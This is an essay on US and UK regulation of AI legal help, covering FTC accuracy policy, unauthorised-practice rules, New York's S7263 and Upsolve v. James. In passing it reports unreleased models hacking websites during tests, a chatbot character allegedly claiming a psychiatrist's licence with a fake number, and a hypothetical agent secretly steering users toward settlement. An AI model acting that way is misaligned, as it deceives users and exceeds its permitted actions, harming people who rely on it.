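On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. It followed a December 2025 executive order directing the FTC to address state laws that require changes to AI models' "truthful outputs". The FTC (2026) says that companies may deceive consumers when they distort outputs for undisclosed ideological ends, and cites Colorado's AI law as pushing them to do so. Inside Privacy (2026), the law firm Covington's blog, notes that the proposal is about how companies steer their systems, whereas earlier cases mostly concerned claims about what AI could do.

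*FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026) explains that the FTC does not think hallucinations and other errors caused by the limits of the technology raise Section 5 issues "in and of themselves", but a company can still deceive people by misrepresenting how likely such errors are. A company whose legal agent invents a court decision would not break the law through that error alone, but it might if it told customers that the agent almost never invents anything.

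Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, calls this a sensible limit that the FTC should keep and expand. The limit protects companies that are candid about their error rates, though it could also reward those that never measure them, since a company that publishes no figure cannot misstate one. But if errors were very frequent, such a company might still be liable for not disclosing that its product was unfit.

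The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees lenders and debt collectors, has been stricter about errors. In 2023 it warned that a financial company could break the law just because its chatbot gave wrong information, if the law required that information to be accurate. Consumer Finance Monitor points out that the FTC's draft departs from that view.

The draft's main theory may fit some legal agents better than it fits the FTC's ideological examples. A company that earns a fee only when its users settle has a reason to build an agent that favours settlement. A defendant with a good defence would expect the agent to look for the best result, and might pay a debt that the collector could not have proved. If the company did not disclose that the agent favours settlement, it would be steering users away from their own objectives, which is the conduct the draft describes.

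Sayyed objects that the FTC has no evidence for its assumption that every AI company promises the best possible answer. The FTC's draft policy relies partly on slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket", which Sayyed regards as puffery. He would limit the policy to verifiable matters, such as whether a system consulted the sources it named. Under that limit, an agent's statement that it had checked the court's current rules could be deceptive, but its opinion that a tenant had a strong case usually could not. This would exclude some of the statements that matter most to users, and it is hard to reconcile with the FTC's older practice of treating an expert's opinion as a factual claim.

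The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register as a proposal with comments due by 31 July, and no final version seems to have followed by early December. Even a final version would not bind a court. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive?* (2026) describes policy statements as the FTC's least binding tool. It adds that the draft's only real enforcement example, about replacing customer service staff, is an ordinary case of exaggerated abilities.

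### Investigations of the chatbot makers

Many people take their legal problems to general chatbots, whose makers have so far faced investigations and lawsuits but no FTC order over claims of competence. According to Claims Journal (2025), the FTC has been examining since 2023 whether ChatGPT breaks consumer protection law. Frankel Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms* describes an earlier demand to OpenAI for its public statements about what its products can do and how accurate they are, its disclosures about their limits, and any research on how well consumers understood them. Such research would help in judging whether disclaimers work, but the FTC has not published any.

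The FTC sent new demands for evidence to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026. A spokesperson confirmed that the agency was looking into possible consumer protection violations, as part of an inquiry that began in the summer (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The demands run to more than 50 pages each and cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to a source quoted in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). It has not accused either company of breaking the law.

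The inquiry followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites during tests. Those incidents have little to do with whether a chatbot can draft a good answer to a debt lawsuit. But the marketing materials could show whether the companies have promised more than they can support, including about legal work.

State attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day as the FTC's first demands, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about ChatGPT's safety and that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice. Tech Policy Press, in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026), counts eight states and notes that Florida had sued in June. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users, and the courts have not ruled on the claims. If the states win, their argument may extend to legal advice, because a company that presents a chatbot as safe for personal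 problems may be implying that it is safe for lawsuits too. The states would still have to show that users understood it that way.

### Powers in Britain and the EU

British and European authorities have stronger powers over exaggerated claims, at least on paper. Since April 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide, without going to court, that a company has broken consumer law, order compensation and impose a fine of up to 10% of the company's worldwide turnover. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, courts and authorities can require a trader to prove a factual claim, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the proof is missing or too weak. This resembles the American substantiation rule. Neither regime is specific to AI, but both would apply to a company that sold consumers an AI agent for legal disputes.

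### How much the cases deter

Businesses with good lawyers have probably noticed the FTC's cases. DLA Piper, Holland & Knight and Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner have written to clients about them, and DLA Piper advises companies to make sure they can support what they say about AI. Small companies may be harder to reach. In September 2026, 20 months after the FTC's final order against DoNotPay, Courtroom5 was advertising that its paid service does the work attorneys do. It may have evidence for that claim, and no regulator has publicly accused it of anything, but the FTC's order has not stopped every other company from comparing its product to a lawyer.

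One reason may be that a settlement binds only the company that signs it. The FTC can sometimes seek fines from other companies that knowingly repeat a practice it has already condemned, but only if the earlier order came from a contested case and not a consent order. DoNotPay's settlement therefore does not increase its competitors' risk of a fine. One contested decision on the phrase "robot lawyer" might do more to change the industry's advertising than several settlements, but the litigation would take years and the FTC might lose.

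Delay weakens deterrence further. Air AI settled within a year of the FTC's complaint, which is fairly quick, but the FTC investigates before it files a complaint, and software keeps changing throughout. OpenAI has replaced its models several times since the ChatGPT investigation began, so any finding about accuracy in 2023 would have little bearing on the product people use now. The agency is also short of commissioners, and only two of a possible five voted on the July 2026 proposal.

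The FTC may also be less likely to hear about problems with legal products. Seven of the last eight AI-washing cases in DLA Piper's count concerned claims made to other businesses. A small business that buys an income scheme can see from its bank account that the income never came. A tenant who loses a case after using an AI agent may blame the judge, the landlord or the facts, and has no reason to complain to the FTC about a document that looked good. If regulators wait for complaints, they will mostly find products whose failures are obvious, like DoNotPay's half-page letter. They would have to pose as customers and pay lawyers to review the documents to find an agent that writes persuasively but regularly overlooks a defence.

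## The case for requiring a licence

Honest advertising helps people choose a product but not judge the legal work it produces. Supporters of licensing therefore argue that some advice should come only from people who have passed an examination, owe duties to their clients and can lose their livelihood for breaching those duties.

A US lawyer usually has to graduate from an accredited law school, pass the state's bar exam and satisfy examiners about their past conduct. According to *Understanding Unauthorized Practice of Law ("UPL") Issues* (2026), a public guide from the Colorado Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel, UPL rules mainly protect people from dishonest, unethical and incompetent providers. They also ensure that whoever gives legal help owes the client loyalty, competence and diligence.

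A duty of loyalty would probably change AI products the most. Advertising law might let a company keep an agent that favours settlement as long as it disclosed this, but lawyers have to put the client's interest first, whatever they disclose. Lawyers paid a share of the settlement also gain from quick deals, but their clients can complain to a body that can take away the lawyer's licence.

Insurance is a weaker part of the argument in the United States. Only Oregon and Idaho require lawyers in private practice to carry malpractice cover, so elsewhere a lawyer may be unable to pay a client's valid claim.

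Unlicensed immigration advice shows why people want licensing. The Colorado guide warns about "notarios", unlicensed consultants who sell this advice. In much of Latin America a notario is a highly trained lawyer, while an American notary mostly witnesses signatures, so the title misleads the people most likely to rely on it. Filing the wrong form can start deportation proceedings, and the guide lists little recourse for victims beyond a possible refund.

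No US state licenses software to practise law, so requiring a licence means that an AI agent must not give legal advice, or that a lawyer must take responsibility for what it produces, as SoloSuit's reviewing lawyers do.

### From the courtroom to the corporation

Walters writes in *Re-Regulating UPL in an Age of AI* that until the late 1920s, Americans without a law licence could generally draft documents and prepare court filings for others, and were barred only from representing someone in court. During the Depression, nearly every state set up a committee on the unauthorised practice of law.

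The change began earlier for companies, when New York made it a crime in 1909 for corporations to practise law. Illinois passed its own ban in 1917. Rigertas (2018), in *The Birth of the Movement to Prohibit the Unauthorized Practice of Law*, traces the campaigns behind such laws back to the bar associations formed in those two states in the late 1800s. These campaigns also helped establish that state courts, not legislatures, have the inherent power to decide what counts as practising law.

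The rules eventually reached even motoring clubs. Engstrom and Stone, in *Auto Clubs and the Lost Origins of the Access-to-Justice Crisis*, describe clubs whose salaried lawyers defended members against speeding tickets, sued other drivers and sometimes handled manslaughter charges in return for the annual membership fee. In a survey of 84 clubs completed in 1931, only four had received complaints from a local bar association. Within a decade, lawsuits by bar associations had shut down the clubs' legal departments.

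The clubs' lawyers all had licences, but the bar associations argued that a corporation could not provide legal services even through them, and the courts agreed. This rule matters for AI because the provider is nearly always a corporation. A company that hired excellent lawyers to check every document could satisfy anyone worried about competence and still break a rule against corporate practice.

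### Colorado, Texas and Illinois

An app that drafts answers to debt lawsuits would face different rules in each of these states.

Colorado has the broadest licensing rule. The Colorado Supreme Court's *Rule Change 2022(17)* (2022), adopted two weeks after ChatGPT's release, forbids non-lawyers to own or control a "website, application, software, bot, or other technology" that interactively provides services involving legal judgment. The rule defines legal judgment as applying "actual or purported knowledge" of the law, beyond an ordinary citizen's, to a particular set of facts. A chatbot that tells a tenant that the landlord gave too little notice provides such a service. Under the rule, it is no defence that the service is free or that the owner never claimed to be a lawyer.

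Colorado does not enforce the rule as broadly as it is written. Its public guide says that AI providers "could be engaged in the unauthorized practice of law", but the office has also published a non-prosecution policy that states what it will not ordinarily pursue.

Texas went the other way after a dispute over Quicken Family Lawyer, a consumer program that helped people prepare their own legal documents. In January 1999 a federal judge ruled that the program broke the state's UPL law and banned its sale. The legislature took up an exemption for software within months, and the House Research Organization's *Exemptions for legal self-help materials from law practice definition* (1999) records the arguments. Supporters pointed out that nobody had documented a consumer complaint about self-help materials, while complaints about lawyers were common. Opponents warned of "cyber lawyers", interactive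 videos that asked about a user's problem and gave an opinion on it, and wanted these to meet the same licensing requirements as human lawyers.

The exemption passed, so Texas's definition of practising law now excludes computer software that clearly and conspicuously states that it is not a substitute for an attorney's advice. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, lifted the ban on the program. But the statute, reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 81.101. Definition*, also preserves the courts' power to decide that other services count as practising law. A court could treat a program that fills in forms as exempt software, but not an agent that negotiates with a collector.

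One group of opponents in 1999 objected that a program could carry the warning while the rest of its packaging promised to replace a lawyer. Courtroom5's announcement comes close to this. The notice at the foot of the page might help Courtroom5 qualify for the Texas exemption, even though the FTC could still find its comparison with attorneys deceptive.

Two statutes from the Illinois General Assembly restrict who can provide legal services, and neither mentions software. The Attorney Act (*705 ILCS 205/1*) forbids anyone without a licence from practising law, charging for legal services or advertising them. Courts can punish violations as contempt, award actual damages and impose a penalty of up to $5,000, which goes to a foundation for equal justice. The 1917 act (*705 ILCS 220/1*) forbids corporations from giving legal advice. Its exemptions (*705 ILCS 220/5*) cover charities, groups that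 help people without means in court, and debt collection companies, but do not mention companies that sell help to people sued by debt collectors.

A non-profit chatbot for tenants would probably avoid the 1917 act but still have to comply with the Attorney Act, while a startup selling the same chatbot could break both. Nippon Life's lawsuit against OpenAI may show whether Illinois's licensing law applies to a general chatbot.

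### DoNotPay in court

In January 2023 Joshua Browder, DoNotPay's chief executive, announced that the company's AI would help a defendant fight a traffic ticket in court the following month. The AI would listen to the hearing through a phone and tell the defendant, through an earpiece, what to say.

The plan was an unusual case because the defendant would have spoken in person, and everyone may represent themselves. But someone who whispers legal arguments to a defendant during a hearing is exercising legal judgment for another person, and it is hard to see why software that does the same should be treated differently. Browder said that several state bars had sent threats, and that one had mentioned possible prosecution and six months in jail. DoNotPay called off the plan before the end of January.

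The threats stopped the plan within weeks, much faster than the official action over DoNotPay's advertising. Criminal penalties deter a company that announces in advance what it will do. They are less useful against an app that drafts papers for thousands of people at home, since no regulator sees the work. Because the plan was stopped, nobody learned whether the AI would have helped the defendant, though a real hearing was a poor place to test it.

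In March 2023 Jonathan Faridian, a customer in California, brought a proposed class action against DoNotPay, accusing the company of practising law without a licence. He had used the service for demand letters, a small claims filing and a job discrimination complaint, and alleged that the results were too poor to use. No court appears to have decided whether the service amounted to practising law.

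MillerKing, an Illinois law firm, also sued in 2023 on behalf of itself and other firms, alleging false advertising and unlicensed practice. A federal judge dismissed the case that November because MillerKing had not shown that it had lost clients to DoNotPay or been harmed in any other way. The two cases suggest that licensing rules are hard to enforce through private lawsuits. Competing lawyers can recognise bad work but may not have lost anything because of it, and the customers it harms may not realise what caused their loss.

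### New York's S7263

New York's Senate Bill 7263 would apply licensing rules directly to chatbots in law, medicine, psychology, engineering and other professions. Its sponsor, Kristen Gonzalez, argued in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (2026) that a person who poses as a doctor and makes someone ill commits a crime, so the same standard should apply to a chatbot that invents a licence.

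The bill's first version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), went much further than that. The Senate rewrote it in May 2026, and the later printed text differs as follows.

| Clause | April 2025 text | May 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Anyone who owns, operates or deploys the chatbot, including government bodies | Private owners, operators and deployers |
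| Developers that only license the technology | Exempt | Exempt |
| What the chatbot may not do | Give any "substantive response, information, or advice", or take any action, that would be unlicensed practice if a person did it | Impersonate a real or fictitious professional in a way that would be unlicensed practice if a person did it |
| Knowledge | Not mentioned | The operator must "knowingly" permit the impersonation |
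| Telling users that they are talking to a chatbot | Required, but no defence | Required, but no defence |
| Users who deliberately get round safeguards | Not mentioned | Operator not liable |
| Who can sue | Anyone harmed, for actual damages, plus legal fees if the violation was wilful | The attorney general, for an injunction and up to $15,000 a day |

Under the first version, an app that drafted an answer to a debt lawsuit could have been illegal even if every screen described it as software. A court's self-help chatbot could also have been illegal if it applied the law to a visitor's facts. Gonzalez said in March 2026 that users could still ask for general information and advice as long as the chatbot did not pose as a professional, but the wording at the time did not include that exception.

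Oliver Roberts, a lawyer and law teacher, criticised this mismatch in *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). He argued that the bill did not define a "substantive" response, that companies would switch off useful features to be safe, and that people without lawyers would suffer most. In *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, the law firm Perkins Coie also expected the bill to push companies to stop providing legal and health information.

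Roberts also objected that the exemption for developers would protect the makers of models such as ChatGPT, who often control how a chatbot behaves. The exemption would protect OpenAI when it licenses its model to a company like DoNotPay, but OpenAI would be responsible for what ChatGPT tells people because it operates ChatGPT itself.

The May version moves the bill from licensing towards policing claims. A chatbot could apparently analyse a tenant's case in detail as long as it did not present itself as a lawyer, although existing UPL law would still apply to whoever ran it. The disclaimer clause originally stopped companies from using a notice to excuse legal advice. It now stops them from arguing that a notice at the top of the page cancels out a chatbot's later statement that it is an attorney. That rule is sensible, because a person in trouble may well believe the later, more specific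 statement.

The word "knowingly" leaves it unclear whether the attorney general must prove that the operator knew about the impersonation. The bill treats every operator as knowing that a chatbot cannot lawfully practise a profession, but a company that never reads its chatbot's conversations could argue that it did not know about the impersonation.

The other major change is the loss of the private right of action, the injured person's right to sue. The bill's title still refers to "liability for damages", but a tenant who lost a home after trusting a fake lawyer would have no claim under the bill and would depend on the attorney general to act. The daily penalty could be large enough to deter a big company, but the bill does not direct the money to victims.

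The New York State Bar Association's committee on AI supported the first version with reservations. In the association's *Memorandum in Support* (2026), the committee argued for starting with the professions where the public's health, safety or constitutional rights are most at stake. It saw no good reason to put interior design in the same bill as medicine, and warned that broad coverage could discourage legitimate uses of AI. It also called it impracticable to print the chatbot notice as large as the biggest text on a website, but the Senate kept that requirement.

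The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) records that the Senate sent it to the Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, shortly after the Assembly's matching bill became eligible for a final vote. Neither chamber seems to have voted since. New York's legislative session ends with the year, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill in 2027.

### Doctors and therapists

Lawmakers have moved faster on health. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, extends the state's ban on falsely claiming a health licence to companies that develop or deploy AI. These companies may not use titles, letters or phrases that imply advice comes from a licensed person. The ban covers both advertising and what the product tells users, and each prohibited term counts as a separate violation. Professional licensing boards can enforce it.

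Illinois restricts the service itself as well as claims about it. Its 2025 therapy law allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy, including through AI. Therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and note-taking, but may not let it make treatment decisions alone or conduct therapy with clients. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. The law still depends partly on how a company describes its product, because it exempts self-help materials that are not presented as therapy. The law firm Dechert (2026) reports that Nevada and Tennessee also restrict AI in mental health, and contrasts these laws with S7263, which covers many professions.

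Lawsuits have accused chatbot companies of breaking older medical licensing laws. In 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters. The state alleged that one character told a state investigator it was a licensed psychiatrist and gave a false licence number. The company says that its characters are fictional and that it tells users so. In California, the parents of a 19-year-old who died of an overdose sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had practised medicine without a licence by advising their son about drugs. Neither case appears to have reached a judgment.

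Pennsylvania has an easier argument than the parents. Anyone can tell from the conversation whether a chatbot claimed to hold a licence, and an investigator can produce the evidence in an afternoon. The parents have to persuade a court that answering questions about drugs amounts to practising medicine, which raises the same difficulty as separating legal information from legal advice.

In law, a narrow rule like California's would have clear benefits. Roberts proposes a similar rule for chatbots, which would forbid false claims of a licence, false claims that a human professional has reviewed the work, and misleading use of protected titles. The ban on false claims of review may matter most in legal disputes, because a user who believes a lawyer has checked a document has little reason to consult another lawyer. But such a rule would not cover an agent that gives poor advice and never mentions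 a licence.

### Reserved activities in England and Wales

England and Wales license a much smaller part of legal work. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves six activities for authorised people: appearing in court for someone, conducting litigation, preparing certain documents such as property transfers, applying for probate (the authority to deal with a dead person's estate), acting as a notary, and administering oaths. It is a crime to carry out a reserved activity without authorisation, or to pretend to be authorised. Almost anyone may charge for ordinary legal advice, although separate rules cover areas such as immigration.

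In most US states, a chatbot risks breaking licensing rules when it tells a particular tenant what to do. In England it may do so freely, but an agent that issues or defends a claim for its user risks conducting litigation, which requires authorisation. The English approach therefore largely exempts chatbots and requires a licence for some of the steps that are hardest to undo. But a bad letter or settlement can also end a case, and clients of unregulated advisers usually cannot complain to the Legal Ombudsman.

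England also has a licensed firm built around AI, called Garfield, which pursues unpaid debts through the small claims process. The Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised it in 2025. Clients approve each step, the system may not propose case law, and named solicitors are accountable for the results. Requiring a licence therefore need not keep AI out of legal work, although Garfield works for creditors, not debtors.

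### Vague rules and lawyers' incomes

The most common complaint is that nobody can say what practising law means. According to Walters, the American Bar Association drafted a definition in 2002, gave up a year later and suggested that regulators use common sense. Rhode and Ricca (2014) found that some states ban unlicensed practice without defining it, while others define it circularly. This vagueness is a serious fault in a law that people can be imprisoned for breaking, and it discourages cautious companies more than reckless ones.

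Supporters can answer that the FTC's test of what a reasonable consumer would understand is also vague, and that courts clarify such standards case by case. But UPL cases seldom produce rulings about software, because companies back down or settle, as DoNotPay did. Colorado's definition is fairly precise, but it is so broad that it covers most of what people want from a legal chatbot, so people have to rely on the regulator's promise of restraint.

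Critics also say that the rules protect lawyers' incomes. Engstrom and Stone conclude that the campaign against the auto clubs came mainly from protectionism during the Depression. Walters cites a 1981 study by Deborah Rhode, which found that only 11% of UPL cases against unlicensed people included a specific allegation of harm to a client. The rules prohibit unlicensed help even when it is excellent, so they can punish someone who has harmed nobody.

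Supporters of licensing can fairly reply to the 11% figure that few clients recognise bad legal work, so a shortage of complaints, whether in Rhode's cases or about Texas software in 1999, is weak evidence that the work was good. The history of the auto clubs is also a better argument against the ban on corporations than against examining and disciplining advisers, since the clubs used qualified lawyers. Still, if supporters cannot identify the harm a licensing rule prevents, they need better evidence than they have usually offered, particularly when they earn money from the rule.

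The hardest objection to answer is that a licence requirement does not protect people who cannot afford a lawyer and so never get licensed help. Nearly all defendants in California's debt cases go without it. Supporters reply that bad help can be worse than none. This is convincing where a wrong step does lasting damage, such as signing away a claim or filing a hopeless immigration application. It is much less convincing for a defendant who would otherwise lose by default, because filing even a mediocre answer to the lawsuit may force the collector to prove the debt.

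Another reply is to license more people. Engstrom and Stone compare law with medicine, where nurse practitioners in most states can examine patients, order tests and prescribe drugs without a doctor's supervision. In 2024 Colorado began licensing legal paraprofessionals, who must pass an exam and can then handle most divorce and child custody matters without a supervising lawyer. It also lets real estate brokers complete approved forms for their own transactions, and lets nonlawyers represent others at unemployment hearings.

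These arrangements weaken the claim that only a full law licence can protect the public, but they also support requiring some check before anyone gives advice. A state could treat AI agents similarly, by examining a system on one kind of case, such as answers to debt lawsuits, and making a named provider accountable for it. Unlike a paraprofessional who has passed an exam, though, an agent can change overnight if the company replaces the model behind it. A licence for an AI agent would have to require new tests after such changes and include a way to discipline the company when the agent fails.

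## The case for leaving people free to use AI legal help

A licensing rule protects people only if they can get a licensed helper. According to *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2d Cir. 2025), a federal appeals court ruling on free legal advice, debt-collection suits make up about a quarter of all cases filed in New York's state courts, and defendants fail to appear in 70% to 90% of them. Many of these defendants owe less than the collector claims, or nothing at all, but a judge who enters a default judgment does not examine the claim. People who want to leave AI legal help alone argue that a rule taking away a helper, even one that gets some things wrong, hurts defendants who would otherwise lose by default.

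In *Brief Amicus Curiae of Pacific Legal Foundation and Quest for Justice, LLC*, submitted to the US Supreme Court in March 2026, Trotter, Forrest and Blevins (2026) concede that people may act on bad advice from a chatbot. But they think that adults should be free to take that risk and that governments should not keep people ignorant for their own good. They compare licensing rules to stopping a drowning man from grabbing a life ring because no licensed lifeguard threw it. They wrote for a libertarian law firm and a company that makes software for people without lawyers.

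The brief therefore combines a claim about results with a claim about liberty. Evidence that AI tools make their users' cases worse would defeat only the claim about results. A life ring nearly always helps, but whether an AI agent does is one of the main questions in dispute.

The argument also depends on what people would do without the tool. Since at least 2015 New York has offered debt defendants a one-page answer form with boxes to tick. Some boxes, such as "It is not my debt", need no explanation. Others mention laches (an unreasonable delay in bringing a claim) or a failure to mitigate damages, which few people without legal training would understand. A tool that explained the boxes would probably improve on the form alone, but one that wrote its own five-page answer might not.

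### The state courts' proposals

The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a non-profit that supports state court systems, runs an AI policy consortium with the Thomson Reuters Institute, part of a company that sells legal software. In August 2025 the consortium published NCSC's *Modernizing Unauthorized Practice of Law Regulations to Embrace AI-Driven Solutions* (2025). It argues that the old distinction between legal information and legal advice no longer makes sense, and offers states three options, which they can combine:

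- change the rules to permit vetted AI tools that meet requirements on disclosure, data security and transparency
- set up a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial of services that the rules would otherwise forbid, as Utah did in 2020
- narrow the definition of UPL to cover only unlicensed people who present themselves as lawyers

Vetting and sandboxes still require a company to get permission, so only the narrower definition would leave people free to use the tools. Alaska already has a similar rule, which people break only if they claim to be attorneys and either represent someone in court or take payment for legal advice or documents. An app that charged for drafting answers to debt suits would apparently be legal there as long as it was not presented as an attorney.

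A definition like this turns licensing law into another way of policing claims, so it too would do little about bad products with modest advertising. The consortium wants to lift restrictions on legal help outside the courtroom, but its definition covers only people who claim to be lawyers. Read literally, it would also let a non-lawyer who made no such claim argue someone else's case before a judge.

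The consortium writes that few of the tools have undergone rigorous study and that a "disappointing number" launched with little evidence of testing. It still favors relaxing the rules because it thinks they already fail. People ask ChatGPT about their cases whatever the rules say, while the rules discourage companies from building something better.

### How vague rules discourage providers

Lawyers say a law has a "chilling effect" when people give up lawful activities for fear that it might cover them. NCSC describes AI companies as working in "legal gray zones" that differ from state to state. Georgia forbids unlicensed people from providing any legal services in court proceedings, while California's statutes don't define legal practice, so the answer depends on past court decisions. Some violations in New York are felonies punishable by up to four years in prison.

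Prosecutions are rare, however, and NCSC calls enforcement "infrequent and ad hoc". It adds that lawyers, not dissatisfied customers, start many of the disputes. The rules may still have an effect, because a company that leaves out a risky feature gives nobody a reason to sue.

Quest for Justice, the software company behind the March 2026 brief, makes tools that help people judge whether they have a claim, write demand letters and organise evidence, mostly for small claims and consumer disputes. According to Trotter and colleagues, UPL rules have forced the company to limit the help its software gives, even in routine matters. This is the company's own account, in a brief asking the court to review those rules. Courtroom5 and SoloSuit sell their services despite similar rules, so the rules don't keep all such products off the market, but it is hard to count the products that were never built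 because of them.

A charity that asks a lawyer whether its tenant chatbot is legal may well be told that it isn't, and drop the idea. The tenant can then put the same question to ChatGPT, which nobody built or checked for that county's housing court. If this happens often, the rules against unlicensed legal advice lead people to a less suitable tool without reducing how much of that advice they get.

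Companies with money can challenge bar regulators under antitrust law, but a startup with five employees could hardly do so. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that a licensing board run by working members of a profession can be liable for restricting competition unless the state actively supervises it. LegalZoom brought an antitrust claim against the North Carolina State Bar, which had accused it of the unauthorized practice of law, and the two sides settled. The state legislature then exempted software that fills in legal documents, subject to conditions.

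### Upsolve v. James

The leading free-speech case on legal advice from non-lawyers concerns human volunteers, not AI. Upsolve, a non-profit that offers free help with debt and bankruptcy, planned to train "Justice Advocates" to advise New Yorkers on the state's answer form. One of them would be John Udo-Okon, a pastor in the South Bronx, who submitted a petition from 114 people seeking free legal advice from him.

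Upsolve designed the programme cautiously. Its 12-page guide gives the volunteer questions to ask about each defence on the form, and explains which answers mean the client should tick the box. Volunteers could not accept payment and had to follow lawyers' rules on confidentiality and conflicts of interest. If a court had already entered a default judgment, they would only give the client a list of resources, including free legal services. Clients would sign an agreement stating that the advocates were not lawyers and that Upsolve accepted no liability for the outcome.

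Both sides agreed that the programme would break New York's UPL law. In January 2022 Upsolve and Udo-Okon sued the state's attorney general, Letitia James, arguing that the First Amendment protected the advice. That May, Judge Paul Crotty temporarily barred James from enforcing the law against them. He held that the law regulated speech based on its content, so it had to pass strict scrutiny, which requires a state to prove that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. He thought New York would probably fail, partly because it could require some targeted training instead of a full law licence.

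The Second Circuit overturned Crotty's order in September 2025, although it agreed that the law regulated speech. James had argued that the law governed conduct, because a person applies legal knowledge to a client's facts before telling the client anything. The court rejected this argument, reasoning that New York would presumably not prosecute volunteers who worked out their advice but never gave it. But it held that the law was content-neutral, because anyone who advises a particular client on any legal subject needs a licence, whether the client is a debtor or a debt collector. The law therefore had to pass only intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

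Upsolve's supporters disagree. In *Upsolve v. James*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Berry and Greenberg (2026) point out that a volunteer may advise someone on financial strategies for a debt but commits a crime by explaining the debt's legal implications. In their view, a law that depends on the subject of a conversation regulates the content of speech. The court answers that the volunteers may discuss the subject in public as much as they like, and need a licence only to advise a particular client about it.

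The case went back to the trial court, where a different judge dismissed it in March 2026. Kaplan (2026), in *Memorandum Opinion Granting Motion to Dismiss and Order*, held that New York did not have to show that Upsolve's volunteers would give bad advice. Licensing only had to serve the state's interests across everyone who might advise people in the middle of a lawsuit. Upsolve could put its whole guide online, including when to tick each box, but could not go through it with a particular person, because that is when people are most likely to rely on bad advice. Lighter requirements might work, but under intermediate scrutiny the choice belonged to the legislature. Kaplan also noted that volunteers could avoid the licence requirement by completing two semesters of law school and joining an approved programme run by lawyers.

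Kaplan ruled on the complaint alone and wrote that no outside evidence could show that the licensing requirements were unreasonably burdensome. As a result, no court weighed evidence on how clients fared with or without a volunteer's help.

On 30 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review the Second Circuit's decision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group's Free Speech Suit* (2026). The next day it ruled 8–1 in *Chiles v. Salazar* that Colorado's ban on "conversion therapy" for minors violated the First Amendment. *Chiles* helps Upsolve because it treats a professional's conversation with a client as protected speech. But Colorado had banned one kind of counselling, while New York requires a licence to give any legal advice. Reason's *Does the First Amendment protect the right to practice therapy* (2026) describes how courts have divided over similar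 licensing rules. Elizabeth Brokamp, a therapist who wanted to treat clients online in other jurisdictions without a local licence, lost in New York and won in Washington, D.C., where the case is on appeal.

Upsolve has appealed to the Second Circuit again. According to the Manhattan Institute's *Amicus Brief*, which supports Upsolve, the important question now is whether New York must produce evidence that the advice harms anyone. The court does not seem to have ruled as of early December 2026, so New York can still enforce its law against the volunteers.

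### Advice from software

It is unclear how much a victory for Upsolve would protect an AI agent, because Kaplan's distinction between publishing a guide and advising a person is hard to apply to software. Suppose Upsolve turned its guide into an online questionnaire that asked the same questions and ticked the boxes. To Upsolve this would look like publishing, since everyone would get the same program, but to a user it would look like personal advice. An agent that read the court papers and recommended defences would look even more like a volunteer adviser.

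Udo-Okon also has something to say to people in the South Bronx, whereas nobody chooses the words of a chatbot's reply. A company could claim the reply as its own speech, but it might not want to. In Nippon Life's lawsuit, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT generates text by predicting words and cannot have the knowledge or intent needed to help someone abuse the courts. Kalish accuses OpenAI of wanting it both ways, because it also calls ChatGPT a helpful tool that "advances access to justice". Both statements can be true, since a tool can be useful without intending anything. But a company that denies anyone meant the words has a weaker claim to be their speaker.

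The argument that best fits AI starts from the user's right to receive information. Trotter and colleagues rely on *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, a 1965 case in which the post office had held back a man's political mail from abroad. The Supreme Court upheld his right to receive it, even though the foreign sender had no free-speech right. By the same reasoning, a tenant might have a right to consult a chatbot, even though the chatbot has no right to speak. Trotter and colleagues object that the Second Circuit did not consider the rights of the people who wanted advice. Applying those rights to advice from AI would be a further step.

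Even if that argument succeeded, it might cover only conversation. The Second Circuit expressly left open whether drafting court papers or appearing in court counts as speech or as conduct, which states can regulate more freely. AI agents draft, file and negotiate, so a state might have to let a chatbot explain a defence but still be able to require a licence before an agent files one.

None of these arguments would protect false advertising. The Supreme Court has protected truthful commercial speech since the 1970s but has consistently allowed governments to ban false or misleading commercial speech. The FTC could therefore have brought its case against DoNotPay even if every UPL law had been unconstitutional. Upsolve's programme would have warned volunteers that they could face prosecution under fraud or consumer-protection laws if they went beyond its terms.

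Statements an agent makes while working are harder to classify. An opinion such as "You have a strong defence" is similar to the advice that Upsolve wants to give, so courts might protect it even when it misleads the user.

### A second-class service

Campaigners for access to justice disagree about Upsolve. Public Citizen's *Second Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction Against Application of Unlawful Practice Law* records that legal services organisations, consumer law experts and civil rights groups backed New York, while the NAACP and the National Center for Access to Justice backed Upsolve.

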